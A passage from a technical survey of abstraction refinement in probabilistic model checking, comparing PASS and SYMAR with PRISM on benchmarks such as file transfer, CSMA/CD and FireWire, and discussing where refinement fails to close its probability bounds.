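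PASS was faster in seven of the eleven runs and PRISM in three, with one tie. The speedups are much smaller than the reductions in states. In the second row, the abstraction is about 370 times smaller than the full model, but PASS was only 3.4 times as fast, because it built and solved a new abstraction in every round and also examined 604 paths.

When the wireless limit rises from 5 to 6, the full model more than doubles in size, but the abstract model stays at 34,000 states. States with a counter above 3 can still reach the goal after a reset, but they don't lie on the most likely paths, so the refinement never splits them. But in the file transfer, almost every detail affects the answer. PASS's *Case Studies*, a web page by the tool's developers, notes that refinement has to reconstruct the whole model if the user wants a precise probability. PASS then has to do all the work PRISM does,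 in addition to eight or nine rounds of refinement.

The comparison favours PASS in two ways. Hermanns and colleagues report the best result from several automatic settings for the initial predicates. Their version of PASS also computes only upper bounds, whereas PRISM computes the probability itself. For the finite models, all the upper bounds agreed with PRISM's results, but a user with only PASS couldn't have known that.

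More importantly for state explosion, none of these runs increases the number of components. The two network models always have two stations, and the runs increase only a back-off limit, a transmission time or the length of a file. The results show that refinement can ignore irrelevant values of a variable, but they provide little evidence about how it would handle twenty processes in parallel.

The previous section's experiments with more components used abstraction without refinement, so the tool didn't have to find its own predicates. Abstraction was somewhat faster than PRISM on Zeroconf with eight hosts but far slower on the token ring with 20 processes. Parallel abstraction was a later response to this kind of problem.

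### Models with infinitely many states

PRISM can't build models with infinitely many states, so it can't be compared with PASS on these. Hermanns and colleagues checked the file transfer for every length above 16 chunks at once, asking how likely it is that the receiver gets nothing although the sender tries to send. An earlier version of PASS had bounded this probability without refinement. With refinement, PASS found its own predicates, 26 to 28 of them in seven or eight rounds. It needed 500 to 700 abstract states and three to five seconds, depending on the number of retries allowed.

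They also checked a sliding window protocol with unlimited sequence numbers. With a window of four, the probability that the number of messages sent exceeds the number received by more than three is at most 3 percent. Checking this took 87 seconds and three rounds. A second question, about timeouts, took 89 seconds.

With only an upper bound and no competing tool for comparison, nobody could tell how close these numbers were to the true probabilities. The later version of PASS, which computes both upper and lower bounds, found that the bounds for the file transfer were exact, but that the true probability in the sliding window protocol is below 3 percent. It also needed far fewer blocks for the timeout question, because the old version had split the range of a timer variable unnecessarily.

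### Bounds for regions of clock values

Splitting creates further work in probabilistic timed automata, the models with real-valued clocks. *Stochastic Games for Verification of Probabilistic Timed Automata* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2009) applies the game-based loop to them. When the tool splits a block, it has to rebuild the transitions into that block, which may force it to split the blocks they come from, and so on back to the start.

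SYMAR, a method by Bryce and colleagues, leaves the blocks unchanged and makes their values more detailed. For each block, it stores a list of regions of clock values, with a lower and an upper bound for each region. "Symbolic" here refers to these regions, and the method does not use decision diagrams.

The previous section described an action with two random results, where the first leads to the target only if the action came immediately and the second only if it came one time unit later. In the version that Bryce and colleagues use, the results have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Each result leads to a block with two regions, one with value 1 and one with value 0. SYMAR tries all four combinations and works out when the action would have to happen:

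| Success after the first result | Success after the second | Time of the action | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0 | 0.6 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0.4 |
| no | no | any other time | 0 |
| yes | yes | impossible | – |

The starting block now has three regions with exact values, and the best choice is to act at once, with probability 0.6. SYMAR has created no new blocks and rebuilt no transitions.

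However, the number of combinations can explode. An action with k results, each leading to a block with r regions, has rᵏ combinations, or 1,000 for three results and ten regions. SYMAR therefore starts with at most three regions per action: the one with the best upper bound, the one with the best lower bound, and a remainder with deliberately loose bounds. It lists all the combinations only if the best behaviour runs through the remainder.

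SYMAR also refines selectively. It first runs the game-based method once, without refinement, to find which actions look best. It then searches from the initial state, following those actions.

Bryce and colleagues compared the two methods on PRISM's own timed benchmarks, with a limit of 20 minutes. These are some of their 24 runs:

| Model | Abstract states, first and last round | Rounds | Game method | SYMAR's search graph | SYMAR |
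|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-repudiation, honest, deadline 524 | 2,107 and 53,221 | 242 | 55.35 s | 8 nodes | 0.51 s |
| Non-repudiation, honest, deadline 526 | 2,113 and 2,113 | 0 | 0.42 s | no search | 0.50 s |
| FireWire, deadline 15,000 | 26,171 and 86,380 | 73 | 234.70 s | 37 nodes | 2.43 s |
| CSMA/CD, abstract, deadline 2,500 | 582,518 and 695,906 | 17 | 870.73 s | 32 nodes | 18.81 s |
| CSMA/CD, abstract, deadline 3,000 | – | – | over 20 minutes | 32 nodes | 29.65 s |
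| Non-repudiation, malicious, deadline 40 | 159,272 and 172,687 | 6 | 53.07 s | 8,806 nodes | 6.49 s |
| Zeroconf, deadline 200 | 811 and 858 | 16 | 0.31 s | 407 nodes | 0.73 s |
| CSMA/CD, full, 8 collisions | 818,139 and 818,273 | 10 | 24.61 s | 644 nodes | 26.62 s |

SYMAR was faster in 16 of the 24 runs. The first row shows the largest gain, a factor of 108. In the second row, the deadline is two units longer, the game method doesn't have to refine, and SYMAR is slightly slower. SYMAR saves time on refinement, so it can gain little where refinement is quick.

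The count of 37 nodes in the FireWire row excludes the preliminary run of the game method, which covers 26,171 abstract states for this model. In the last row, the preliminary run takes 98 percent of SYMAR's time. This run covers every reachable combination of a control location and a clock region, so if the locations of parallel automata multiply, they multiply for SYMAR as well. SYMAR improves how clocks are handled but does not reduce the state explosion caused by concurrency.

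The experiments also tested PRISM's backward reachability engine, which enumerates clock regions backwards from the target without refinement and handles only maximum probabilities. It was the fastest of the three methods on the full CSMA/CD model and on one non-repudiation run. On Zeroconf with a deadline of 400, it took 17.6 seconds, compared with 2.03 for the game method and 1.67 for SYMAR.

### Where refinement breaks down

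Refinement can need a separate round for every value of a variable. Suppose the counter in the earlier example always starts at 1,000 and each step succeeds with probability 0.999. The true probability of reaching 0 is then about 0.37. If each round separates one more value, the lower bound stays at 0 and the upper bound falls slowly, to about 0.61 after 500 rounds. The interval closes only when the tool has separated nearly all the values. By then it has solved about a thousand abstract models, the last of them as large as the original.

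Poor predicates can recreate the full product in one step. Hermanns and colleagues found that taking initial predicates from the guards sometimes speeds up the search, and in the lock the guards of process 1 were a good start. But the guards of all 20 processes together distinguish states by whether each process is idle, waiting or critical. Every reachable state then has its own block, so there are 11.5 million blocks when five would be enough.

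For some questions, no choice of predicates helps. When 20 components all have different failure rates, for example, an exact answer requires keeping every state separate. Refinement is then useful only if the user accepts an interval and the interval becomes narrow long before the blocks have been split into single states.

The interval may also never close. In SYMAR, the value of a block on a cycle can depend on its own earlier value, so a loose bound may stay loose. Bryce and colleagues prove that the true probability always lies within the bounds, but not that the bounds meet. The bounds did meet, to within the required precision, in every benchmark SYMAR ran. If they don't, the tool reports the current interval.

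In infinite models, even a correct interval can be useless. When a tool bounds the expected number of coin flips until the first heads, one block always contains all the larger counts, however many values the tool separates, so the upper bound stays infinite although the answer is 2. Barsotti and Wolovick point out that such tools have to cut off or approximate an unbounded variable somewhere, and that their linear expressions avoid this.
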